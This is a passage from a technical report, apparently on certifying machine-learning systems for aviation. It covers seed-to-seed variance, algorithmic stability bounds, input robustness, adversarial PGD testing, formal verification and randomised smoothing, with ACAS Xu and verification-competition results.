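If one run scores 94.3% and another 94.6%, the second model may be better, or it may have been lucky on the borderline images in the test set. Jordan distinguished between these possibilities by training a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths.

Let eᵢ be 1 if a run gets test example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let εᵢ be the share of runs that get it wrong. For a test set of n examples, the variance of the test error across runs is

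Var(test error) = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where the covariance sum runs over all pairs of different examples. The terms εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) act like separate coin flips, one per example, and their contribution shrinks as the test set grows. The covariances are positive when errors rise and fall together, as they do if some runs are worse across the board. To estimate the variance of the true error, meaning the error over the whole population of images that the test set samples, Jordan subtracts the coin flips:

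Var(true error) ≈ n/(n − 1) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

After 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points across runs. If each run's errors on different test examples were independent, chance alone would give 0.145 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.033 points for real differences between models. Jordan also found small differences in a simpler experiment, which split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

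Jordan also derives a shortcut for two-class problems. It relies on calibration across runs: among the images that 30% to 40% of the networks call a cat, 30% to 40% really are cats. When this holds and true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of the test error is approximately

Var(test error) ≈ error rate / (2n)

With 5% error and 10,000 test examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. It closely matched the measured variance on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. A developer can use it to estimate test-set noise after a single run, then compare that estimate with the spread across later runs.

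The result holds for standard, fully trained image networks, including those trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, where the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points. It fails when training is short. After 4 epochs on CIFAR-10, true accuracy varied by 0.52 points. It can also fail in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a pretrained model further for a specific task. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one.

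The most important exception for certification occurs when test conditions differ from training conditions. Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet models on sketches of the same kinds of object, and the true standard deviation rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. At that level, a group of about 50 runs would typically include two models more than a point apart. Jordan could not explain the increase. If a condition in the ODD, such as snow on the runway, is rare in the training data, runs with different seeds may differ more under that condition than the overall test score suggests. An applicant should compute the spread separately for such conditions.

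### Equal accuracy with different decisions

Jordan's decomposition concerns average accuracy, which can stay constant across runs while the individual errors change. Of the fully trained networks, 36% classified one CIFAR-10 test image correctly and 61% classified another correctly. The fraction that got both right was almost exactly the product of these two rates, as it would be if the two outcomes were independent. The choice of run therefore matters a great deal to someone who depends on the model for inputs like these.

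Two runway detectors that are each 95% accurate on the same 1,000 images can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 10% of them. Each makes 50 errors, so they never disagree if they give the same wrong answers on the same 50 images, and they disagree on 100 images if their errors don't overlap. They can't disagree on more than 100, because at least one detector is wrong whenever they disagree. Finding the actual rate requires comparing their outputs on the same images.

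Summers and Dinneen's results, with all sources of randomness active, show how loosely the two measures are related:

| Task and network | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.046 | 0.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 0.18 | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.43 | 20.1% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | 0.10 | 20.7% |

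Across repeated runs, the ImageNet models have less than a quarter of the accuracy spread of the 6-layer networks, but they disagree with each other slightly more. The larger ImageNet test set averages out more of the random differences on individual examples, which narrows the spread in accuracy without making the models' predictions more alike.

These figures also fit Jordan's account. If two runs disagree on a share D of the n test inputs, independent errors can produce a standard deviation in accuracy of at most √(D/2n). For the 14-layer network that limit is 0.23 points, close to the 0.26 measured. Test-set noise could therefore explain most of the spread in accuracy, but the runs still disagree on 10.7% of inputs. LM-11 lacks a figure like this as a baseline.

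Overall figures can hide a failure in one class. With ten classes of equal size, a 20-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 2 points, and gains in other classes can cancel that. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports an extreme case from fine-tuning large language models to reason in Greek. In one logic test, the model had to judge statements true, false or unknown. Changing only the seed cut the share of true statements it recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead, while results for the other classes changed little. In aviation, a retrained detector might similarly miss one type of runway marking, and an applicant would find this only by comparing runs class by class.

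The report should also give the worst run's score separately, because the mean can hide it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration with three seeds and got overall scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The mean is 73.8, which is 5.1 points above the worst run and more than 2 points below the other two.

Disagreement rates don't measure how close each decision was to the threshold. If a detector reports a runway whenever its output exceeds 0.5, outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same decision, but slightly thicker haze might push the first below 0.5. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) therefore proposes comparing the outputs before the threshold is applied, using the distribution of the logit gap, a measure of the network's confidence. This comparison can reveal differences between models that make the same decisions.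 It should be used alongside the disagreement rate, because two models can have identical distributions of confidence and still be confident about different images.

### How many runs are needed

The number of runs needed depends on what they are meant to establish. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an estimate of their standard deviation has a typical error of about 24% with ten runs and about 7% with a hundred. Disagreement between models takes fewer runs to estimate, because ten models form 45 pairs and each pair is compared on the whole test set, although pairs that share a model are not independent.

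Comparing two training procedures can take many more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of seeds per procedure:

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With their three seeds, they estimated σ at 4.4 points. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points would then take 11 seeds per procedure, and detecting 3.2 points would take 40, neither of which was feasible for them. The estimate of σ is very rough because it comes from only three runs. Its 95% confidence interval extends from about half the measured value to six times it, so detecting the 6.3-point difference could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per procedure.

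Using too few runs can reverse a study's conclusion. Okoe-Mensah compared two sources of index terms for classifying articles on opioids, using a medical version of BERT and five seeds. The automatic terms did better with four seeds, by up to 0.127 on the reading-saved scale, and the expert terms did better with the fifth, by 0.082.

Ruling out rare failures takes many runs. Suppose the applicant defines a failed run as one whose model misses its accuracy requirement, and none of 100 independent runs fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that outcome is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p = 2.95%. A failure rate of almost 3% is therefore still compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. Coakley and Gundersen note that most studies use three to ten seeds. At a failure rate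 of 3%, ten runs would include no failures 74% of the time.

### What reduces the variability

Deterministic routines are worth their drawbacks when an investigator may need to reconstruct exactly how a model was trained. They let the developer reproduce one run, but they do not reduce the differences between runs with different seeds. Averaging the scores of many runs gives a better estimate of what the training procedure achieves, but it does not change the single model that the aircraft carries.

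An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, which reduces the differences between training runs. Summers and Dinneen compared several versions on CIFAR-10. In a snapshot ensemble, the developer saves copies of the model at several points in one training run and averages their predictions. Another method applies a single model to flipped and cropped copies of each input and averages the predictions.

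| Method | Training cost | Disagreement between two repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1× | 10.7% |
| Flipped and cropped inputs | 1× | 6.9% |
| Snapshot ensemble of 5 | 1× | 6.1% |
| Snapshots with flipped and cropped inputs | 1× | 4.6% |
| Ensemble of 5 separate runs | 5× | 4.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 separate runs | 20× | 2.0% |

Even two 20-model ensembles disagree on one image in fifty. The methods that save training time still make operation slower, because the target computer has to evaluate five models, or one model on at least 81 versions of the input. That could be too slow for a camera system with a deadline for each frame. Snapshot ensembles also brought no improvement on MNIST.

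Averaging does not correct errors that most runs share. If 64% of networks give the same wrong answer for an image, a large ensemble will probably give that answer almost every time. The ensemble would then be more stable than its members on that image, but also wrong more often.

Changes to training can reduce the variation between runs before any averaging. In Jordan's experiments on CIFAR-10, removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training data each lowered average accuracy to 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with the reduced data. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold.

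Training many models and keeping the best helps only if the runs differ in true accuracy. Jordan found almost no gain from this for fully trained CIFAR-10 networks. For BERT, a larger model, a good validation score did predict a better test score. A developer who selects a run this way should record how many others the team discarded, because the selected model's score does not show how often the procedure fails.

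## How sensitive learning is to individual training examples

Algorithmic stability concerns the effect of changing one training example, whereas experiments with different seeds keep the data fixed. Theorists study it mainly because it limits overfitting, where a model does much better on its training examples than on new ones. If a training procedure is stable enough, the model's error on the training data is a good guide to its error on new data of the same kind.

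### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave the definition that most later work builds on. Let ℓ(f, z) be the loss of model f on example z, and let D∖i be the dataset D without its i-th example. A deterministic training procedure A has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A(D), z) − ℓ(A(D∖i), z)| ≤ β

for every dataset D of n examples, every i and every possible example z. This is a strict condition, because it covers datasets that nobody would collect and the one test input where the loss changes most. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it can change the loss by up to 2β. Many later papers define stability by replacement, and their constants can be twice as large for the same procedure.

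The definition does not work for plain class decisions. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, deleting an example either changes no decision anywhere or changes some loss by 1. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) points out that β can then be below 1 only if the procedure returns the same model whatever its data. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use the classifier's numerical output before the threshold. Their loss falls linearly from 1 at the threshold to 0 at a chosen distance γ on the correct side. If deleting an example changes the output by at most β, it changes this loss by at most β/γ.

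### Why a stable procedure cannot overfit much

The proof compares the true error, which is the average loss on new examples, with the average loss on the training examples.

1. Take a new example z′ from the same source as the training data, put it in the place of one training example, and retrain. The new model's loss on z′ is, on average, the same as the old model's loss on its own training examples, because in both cases the model trained on the example in question.
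2. The average gap between true error and training error is therefore the average difference in loss on z′ between a model that did not train on z′ and a model that did. Their datasets differ in one example, so the average gap is at most 2β.
3. A small average could still hide large gaps for unlucky datasets. But replacing one example changes the true error by at most 2β and the training error by at most 2β + M/n, where M is the largest possible loss. The gap can therefore move by at most 4β + M/n.
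4. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often a quantity strays from its average when it depends on many independent examples and none of them can move it far.

Together these steps give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M) × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples, a loss of at most 1 and 99% confidence, the square root is 0.0152. If β = 0.0001, the bracket equals 5 and the bound adds about 0.08 to the training error. If β = 0.001, the bracket equals 41 and the bound adds about 0.62. For a model with 2% training error, the bound then guarantees only that the true error is at most about 64%, which is almost uninformative.

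Even when β = 0, the allowance is 0.015, the same as a separate test set of 10,000 examples would give. The bound is therefore never tighter than the one from such a test set, but β is a property of the training procedure, so the same allowance applies after retraining on new data. The proof assumes independent examples, and consecutive camera frames from one landing are not independent.

### Constants for regression and gradient descent

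Bousquet and Elisseeff calculated β for regularised least squares, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared size of the weights. If the labels and predictions lie between 0 and B, and no input vector is longer than κ, then

β ≤ 2κ²B² / (λn)

With κ = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, λ = 1 gives β = 0.0002, and the bound adds 0.14 to the training error. With λ = 0.1, the bound adds more than 1, so it is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

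A larger penalty makes the procedure more stable but worsens its fit to the data. In the four-point example, λ = 1 lowers the slope from 1.99 to 1.76, so the model predicts 7.02 at x = 4, where the label is 7.8. Raising that label by 1.0 then moves the slope by 0.118 instead of 0.133. Bousquet and Elisseeff accept the poorer fit, and write that a stable procedure has to allow a significant number of training errors.

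Their result applies to the exact minimum of the loss, whereas developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from one randomly chosen example or a small batch at a time. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analysed this procedure by comparing two runs that make the same random choices on datasets of n examples that differ in only one. The runs are identical until they reach that example, which happens at any given step with probability 1/n. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and the steps are small, an update on a shared example never widens the gap between the two sets of weights. Otherwise the gap can grow at every step, as it did in Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiments.

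In the table, L bounds the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, b bounds how fast that slope changes, and T is the number of steps.

| Loss | Step size | Limit on the stability constant |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | At most 2/b | (2L²/n) × sum of the step sizes |
| Strongly convex (curvature at least μ), weights kept in a bounded region | Constant, at most 1/b | 2L² / (μn) |
| Not convex, between 0 and 1 | Never increasing, at most c/t at step t | (1 + 1/(bc)) / (n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(bc+1)) × T^(bc/(bc+1)) |

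These constants are averages over the random choices made in training, and they limit only the average gap between true and training error. In the convex case, with L = 1, 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, the constant is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. Hardt and colleagues conclude that shorter training helps a model to generalise. Without convexity, the constant after ten passes with c = 1 is 0.09 if b = 1 but 4.1 if b = 10, and the step size would also have to fall to 0.0001 by the end of the first pass.

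Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, lowers the constant L, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, lowers the constant b. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, may make training less stable. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved that training with momentum remains stable for smooth convex losses. For a momentum setting of m, their limit is larger than the one without momentum by a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^1.5, which is about 32 at m = 0.9, but the actual loss of stability may be smaller. Their limit applies to how far the weights move on average when one example changes, so it is weaker than a worst-case limit.

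### Sharper bounds

In the 2002 bound, the main stability term is proportional to β√n, so more data tightens the bound only if β falls faster than 1/√n. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) replaced this term with one proportional to √β. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) made it proportional to β, apart from logarithmic factors. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) shortened the proof and removed some of the logarithms, but a factor of log n remained.

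Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that factor too. If γ now stands for the largest change in loss from replacing one example, their bound is

gap ≤ e × [ 33γ ln(e²/δ) + M √( 2 ln(e²/δ) / n ) ]

where e is about 2.718. The large constants make it worse than the 2002 bound for small datasets. With β = 0.0001, and therefore γ up to 0.0002, it allows a gap of 0.22 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.08 from the older bound. For a million examples and the same β, it allows 0.13 compared with 0.61.

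*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) shows that some uniformly stable procedures have a generalization gap of about γ + M/√n. At a fixed confidence level, later work can therefore improve only the constants unless it makes further assumptions.

### Networks that can fit random labels

All these bounds need a small β or γ, and large networks do not appear to have one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image network with about 1.6 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It learned all of them and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same network with the same settings, it again learned every training example, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

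The gap between training and test error was therefore 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. A uniform stability constant must hold for every possible dataset, including randomly labelled ones. By Hardt and colleagues' theorem, the average gap cannot exceed this constant, so the constant must be about 0.90 or more for this procedure. The bound for correctly labelled data is then also about 0.90 or more, although the actual gap is 0.14. Hardt and Recht accept this objection in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), but they think a weaker, data-dependent form of stability might still work.

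Nearest-neighbour classification shows why a weaker form might help. This method gives each new input the label of the closest training example, so it normally makes no training errors. Deleting one example changes the decision on a new input only if that example was the closest, which has a probability of at most 1/n. For 10,000 examples, the average change in loss is therefore at most 0.0001, even though the worst-case change is 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff call the average version hypothesis stability, and derive a bound from it:

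true error ≤ leave-one-out error + √( (M² + 6Mnβ) / (2nδ) )

The leave-one-out error is the average loss when each training example is predicted by a model trained on all the others. At 99% confidence, the bound adds 0.19 to this error for the nearest-neighbour method, which is loose but still informative. A procedure can therefore fit its training data exactly and still have a stability guarantee.

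Nobody has yet turned this kind of analysis into a usable figure for a system such as a runway detector. Lei and colleagues cite recent stability analyses that reach the best possible rates for some neural networks, but their own theorem requires a convex loss. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen take γ as given, so their bound does not help when γ is close to 1. An applicant who needs a limit on the generalisation gap may do better with PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to a weighted vote of many models. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) includes these bounds in a survey of possible certification evidence and describes them as well known for being tight.

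### Stability averaged over seeds

Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition covers only deterministic procedures. For procedures that involve chance, Hardt and colleagues require that

average over s of [ ℓ(A(D, s), z) − ℓ(A(D′, s), z) ] ≤ ε

for every example z and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example. Later work such as *Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses the same definition. The average is enough to limit the expected overfitting, but it does not limit how much two runs with different seeds may differ.

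A training procedure can be perfectly stable under this definition even if separate runs produce models that disagree. For example, a procedure could ignore its data and flip a coin. If the coin lands heads, it returns a model that always reports a runway, and if tails, one that never does. The average loss on any image is 0.5 whatever the data, so ε = 0, but half of all pairs of runs disagree on every image. ε is still 0 if the definition fixes the seed instead of averaging over it, because the coin then lands the same way for both datasets.

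Useful models can behave in the same way. For the CIFAR-10 image that 36% of Jordan's networks classified correctly, seed-averaged stability would keep that share near 36% when one training example changes. If the runs are independent, exactly one network is still correct in 46% of pairs. A proof that stochastic gradient descent is stable therefore cannot replace multi-seed experiments in an analysis for LM-11.

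Replicability is a different requirement. It concerns two entirely fresh datasets D₁ and D₂ from the same source, and requires exactly the same model from both when the runs share a seed:

P[ A(D₁, s) = A(D₂, s) ] ≥ 1 − ρ

Ordinary least squares fails this test because fresh data almost always changes the slope a little. Rounding the slope to a randomly positioned grid can fix this. Suppose two datasets give slopes of 1.99 and 2.00, and the seed sets the position of a grid with a spacing of 0.1. If the procedure rounds each slope to the nearest grid point, the results differ only when a rounding boundary falls between 1.99 and 2.00, which happens with 10% probability. The rounding adds an error of up to 0.05.

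Runs must share a seed, because different seeds would give different grids and almost always different slopes. The coin-flipping procedure is also perfectly replicable, since it ignores the data and the shared seed fixes the coin. A developer who wants different seeds to produce similar models has to measure that similarity directly.

### Testing sensitivity in practice

Retraining can prove that β is at least a certain size but cannot prove that β is small, because the definition covers every dataset and every test input. Practical tests therefore measure how sensitive the training procedure is on the developer's own data.

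The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which deletes one example, retrains, compares the two models and repeats this for every example. With 10,000 examples and one hour per run, that takes about 14 months on one machine. Testing 100 randomly chosen examples takes about four days, but if ten of the 10,000 examples are highly influential, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Leave-one-out retraining also misses the influence of groups. Deleting one of twenty nearly identical frames changes little, even if the model depends heavily on them as a group.

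For deep networks, seed noise is a bigger obstacle. Deleting an example changes the batches, and Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that even such a tiny change can make two runs disagree as much as runs with different seeds do. The tester therefore has to compare averages over many seeds. For an image that half the runs classify correctly, detecting a rise to 60% takes about 500 runs on each dataset, by the formula Kirouane and Petrocheilos use. Detecting a rise to 51% takes more than 50,000.

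Bootstrap resampling takes less computation. The developer draws n examples at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, trains a model on them, and does this perhaps a hundred times. The results show how much the model depends on which data the developer happened to collect, provided that the developer compares them with a seed-only baseline. They do not give a value for β, because each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, a far larger disturbance than one deletion.

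The same hundred runs also give a rough estimate of each example's effect, because about 37 of the models were trained without that example and 63 with it. For an image that half the models get right, an example would have to shift that share by about 20 percentage points for its effect to be distinguishable from noise. Resampling also cannot reveal the effect of conditions missing from the dataset, such as snow, because every sample lacks them too. When many frames come from the same flight, the developer should resample whole flights, because otherwise near-copies of the omitted frames remain in the training data.

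Label-noise tests measure how wrong training labels affect a model. Zhang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label, with probability p, by a randomly chosen class, and varied p from 0 to 1. About one replacement in ten picks the correct label, so p = 0.2 makes about 18% of the labels wrong. The networks fitted the training data perfectly at every noise level, so a low training error does not show that the labels are correct. Their test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased.

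Such a test is practical, since five noise levels with five seeds each take 25 runs. But models tolerate random errors better than the systematic ones that people make. If annotators mark every snow-covered runway as "no runway", the model will learn that rule, and a test with random errors will not reveal this failure.

Influence estimates avoid retraining altogether. They use calculus to approximate how the weights would change if one example disappeared:

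change in weights ≈ H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on that example and H is the curvature of the total loss. For the last of the four points, g = 1.28 and H = 60, so the estimated change in the slope is g/H = 0.021. Deleting the point and refitting changes the slope by 0.046. The estimate is too low because the deleted point contributes more than half of the curvature. With thousands of examples the error is usually small, because each example contributes little to the curvature.

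For a deep network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so engineers have to approximate it. The method also assumes that training ended at a minimum and that retraining would end near the same one, but repeated runs of a deep network often end at different points. The estimates are most useful for choosing which examples to delete in a leave-one-out test, because a random sample would probably miss the influential ones.

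## How a fixed model responds to disturbed inputs

Sensor noise, haze over a runway or a deliberate attack can alter a fixed model's input. Engineers usually check input stability around one input at a time.

### Stability around one input

For a model that returns a number, such as the helicopter weight estimator, local stability at an input x means that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

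As before, δ limits the disturbance to the input and ε limits the change in the output. For a classifier, the decision at every x′ within δ of x has to be the same as at x. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call this condition local robustness in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They use ε for the limit on the input, so readers of test reports have to check which limit ε refers to.

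The bars stand for a distance, and the claim depends on which distance is used. Under the ℓ∞ distance, every input value may move by up to δ. Under the ℓ2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance, δ limits all the changes combined. In a small colour image with 3,072 values on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, an ℓ2 limit of 36 lets one value change by 36, or all of them by about 0.65 each.

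The Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

K = max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

If a model has Lipschitz constant K, an input disturbance of size δ moves the output by at most Kδ. For the line y = 1.99x, K is 1.99. A neural network may be steepest far from the input in question, so a local constant, which covers only nearby inputs, often gives a tighter limit.

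A classifier also needs a margin, the gap m(x) between its two highest scores. If K limits how fast the top score's lead over any other score can change, the decision stays the same for every disturbance smaller than the safe distance m(x)/K. If K limits only each score separately, the top score can fall while another rises, and the safe distance may halve. A large margin alone does not show that a decision is robust, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes both the margin and K ten times larger without changing the decisions or the safe distance.

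### Noise, weather and attackers

Sensor noise is the mildest disturbance, and engineers can measure its size for each sensor and set δ to match. Adverse conditions such as snow, glare or a dirty lens change many input values by large amounts, although the right answer often stays the same. An adversary picks whichever disturbance does the most harm. Objective LM-12 in EASA's *Concept Paper* covers sensor noise, and LM-13 covers adverse conditions and attacks.

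EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, distinguishes image disturbances at the pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels. One of its test cases is speech recognition for air traffic control, with a target word error rate of 10% despite background noise, fast speech, and French and Chinese accents. An accent changes the sound wave far more than a faint hiss does, so it falls outside any small bound δ on the change in the input.

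Attackers usually search for harmful changes to the input by projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate how the loss depends on each input value, move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pull back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeat. This works because small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose a score is a sum of 3,072 inputs with weights of equal size, and an attacker moves every input by δ in the harmful direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and their typical effect would be √3072, or about 55, times smaller. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail under an attack no larger than that noise.

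### Disturbance tests and statistical sampling

In a perturbation test, the engineer disturbs selected inputs and compares the outputs. One changed decision disproves stability at that input and gives the engineer a case to investigate. Passing the test shows stability only for the disturbed inputs the engineer ran.

Even a directed attack can miss a failure. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools that try to prove or disprove properties of networks. One set of 60 problems includes failures that its designers made hard to find with projected gradient descent (PGD). SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for failures only with PGD, found none of them, while the winning tool found 45.

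Statistical sampling draws disturbances from a stated distribution and puts an upper bound on how often they cause failures. As with failed training runs, 3,000 independent disturbances without a changed decision put the failure rate below about 0.1%, and lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million disturbances. This is useful for sensor noise, which is random, but gives no protection against an attacker, who may deliberately find the one harmful disturbance in a million.

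The engineer also has to decide what counts as a sample. One hundred noisy copies of each of 30 images are not 3,000 independent samples of flight conditions. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit scheme from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA that requires a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance levels based on risk, and a test on independent samples from that domain. The scheme supports a claim about average performance across the domain, but not about the worst disturbance of any particular input.

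### Proof by bounds and by search

Formal verification covers every disturbance within δ, including untested ones. A verifier is sound if it never classifies an unstable input as stable. It is complete if, given enough time, it also finds either a proof or a counterexample in every case.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows how this works:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

f(x) = h₁ − h₂

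The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, is a common nonlinear step in neural networks. Suppose a network built from ReLUs has an output f(x) that is 0 for negative x, rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. A detector uses this network and reports a runway when f(x) is above 0.5. At x = 1.2 the output is 1, and the engineer wants to prove that no disturbance to x of up to 0.3 can change the decision.

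Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through the network:

1. The input lies between 0.9 and 1.5.
2. So does h₁, because the input is positive throughout.
3. The quantity x − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5.
4. The output is therefore at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and at most 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

The true output lies between 0.9 and 1, so the decision is safe, but the proof fails because the computed lower limit of 0.4 is below the threshold. The bound becomes loose in step 4, which combines the smallest h₁, at x = 0.9, with the largest h₂, at x = 1.5, although no single input produces both. At x = 1.2, interval bounds can prove stability only for disturbances below 0.25, although the decision holds for all disturbances below 0.7.

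A simple Lipschitz calculation is just as loose here. Multiplying the layers' constants, each √2, gives K = 2. The output is 0.5 above the threshold, so the calculated safe distance is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The network's true constant is 1, which gives a safe distance of 0.5. Mangal and colleagues point out that in deep networks the looseness multiplies with every layer.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. In this range h₁ equals x, and the line (5/6)(x − 0.9) never falls below h₂. Therefore

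f(x) ≥ x − (5/6)(x − 0.9) = x/6 + 0.75 ≥ 0.9

and the proof succeeds. The upper limit depends on which line the tool puts under h₂. With h₂ ≥ 0 it gets f(x) ≤ 1.5, but with h₂ ≥ x − 1 it gets f(x) ≤ 1. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such lines automatically to tighten the result.

A straight line cannot match a ReLU exactly around the point where the unit switches on, and the resulting small errors accumulate in a large network. Exact search removes these errors by splitting the problem into separate cases at that point. Between x = 0.9 and x = 1, h₂ is zero and f(x) = x. Between x = 1 and x = 1.5, f(x) = 1. Together they give the true range, 0.9 to 1. But 50 units that can switch may create up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. The leading tools therefore use branch and bound, which calculates quick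 bounds first and splits only the cases the bounds leave undecided.

A linear bound without search is sound but incomplete, so a proof may fail simply because the bound was loose. Even a complete proof normally assumes exact arithmetic, so it may not hold for the converted program, which rounds.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the model with a vote. The program adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most frequent class. Two nearby inputs produce almost the same cloud of noisy copies, so the vote changes only gradually, whatever network is inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability p above one half, the vote stays the same for every disturbance with an ℓ2 size below

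R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The engineer has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the model classifies 990 of 1,000 noisy copies as showing a runway. Then p is at least 0.976 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.49. If it classifies all 1,000 that way, R is still only 0.62, and the same result on 100,000 copies raises R to 0.95. More noise also increases R, but only while the model can still classify the noisy copies.

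This method works for networks of any size because it never analyses the weights. The sampling takes a lot of computation, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate the method on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the vote over many runs of the model, not to a single run. It therefore doesn't apply if the aircraft runs the model only once per frame to save time.

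### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, stores its advice in large lookup tables that researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce. The standard verification test uses 45 of these networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and computes a score for each of five possible turn advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

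Ten properties describe how the networks should behave over whole ranges of states. A property might require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. In the original work, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish.

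In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds each, three tools solved all 186 problems. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of the properties were false. PGD alone, as run in SuperSimple, found counterexamples to 38 of the 47 false properties and missed the other nine. SuperSimple's bounds, without any search, proved 54 of the 139 true properties, so most of the proofs needed more than simple bounds.

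A counterexample gives an exact state that engineers can replay in a simulator, but it does not show how often aircraft get into that state or whether the wrong advisory would lead to a collision. The 2026 competition also included 50 problems on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output never reverses direction as an input grows. Four tools found violations in all 50. The lookup tables may not be monotonic either, so these violations are not necessarily training errors.

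### Network size and solve rates

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 the main track grew to 24 sets with 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%). The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the sets.

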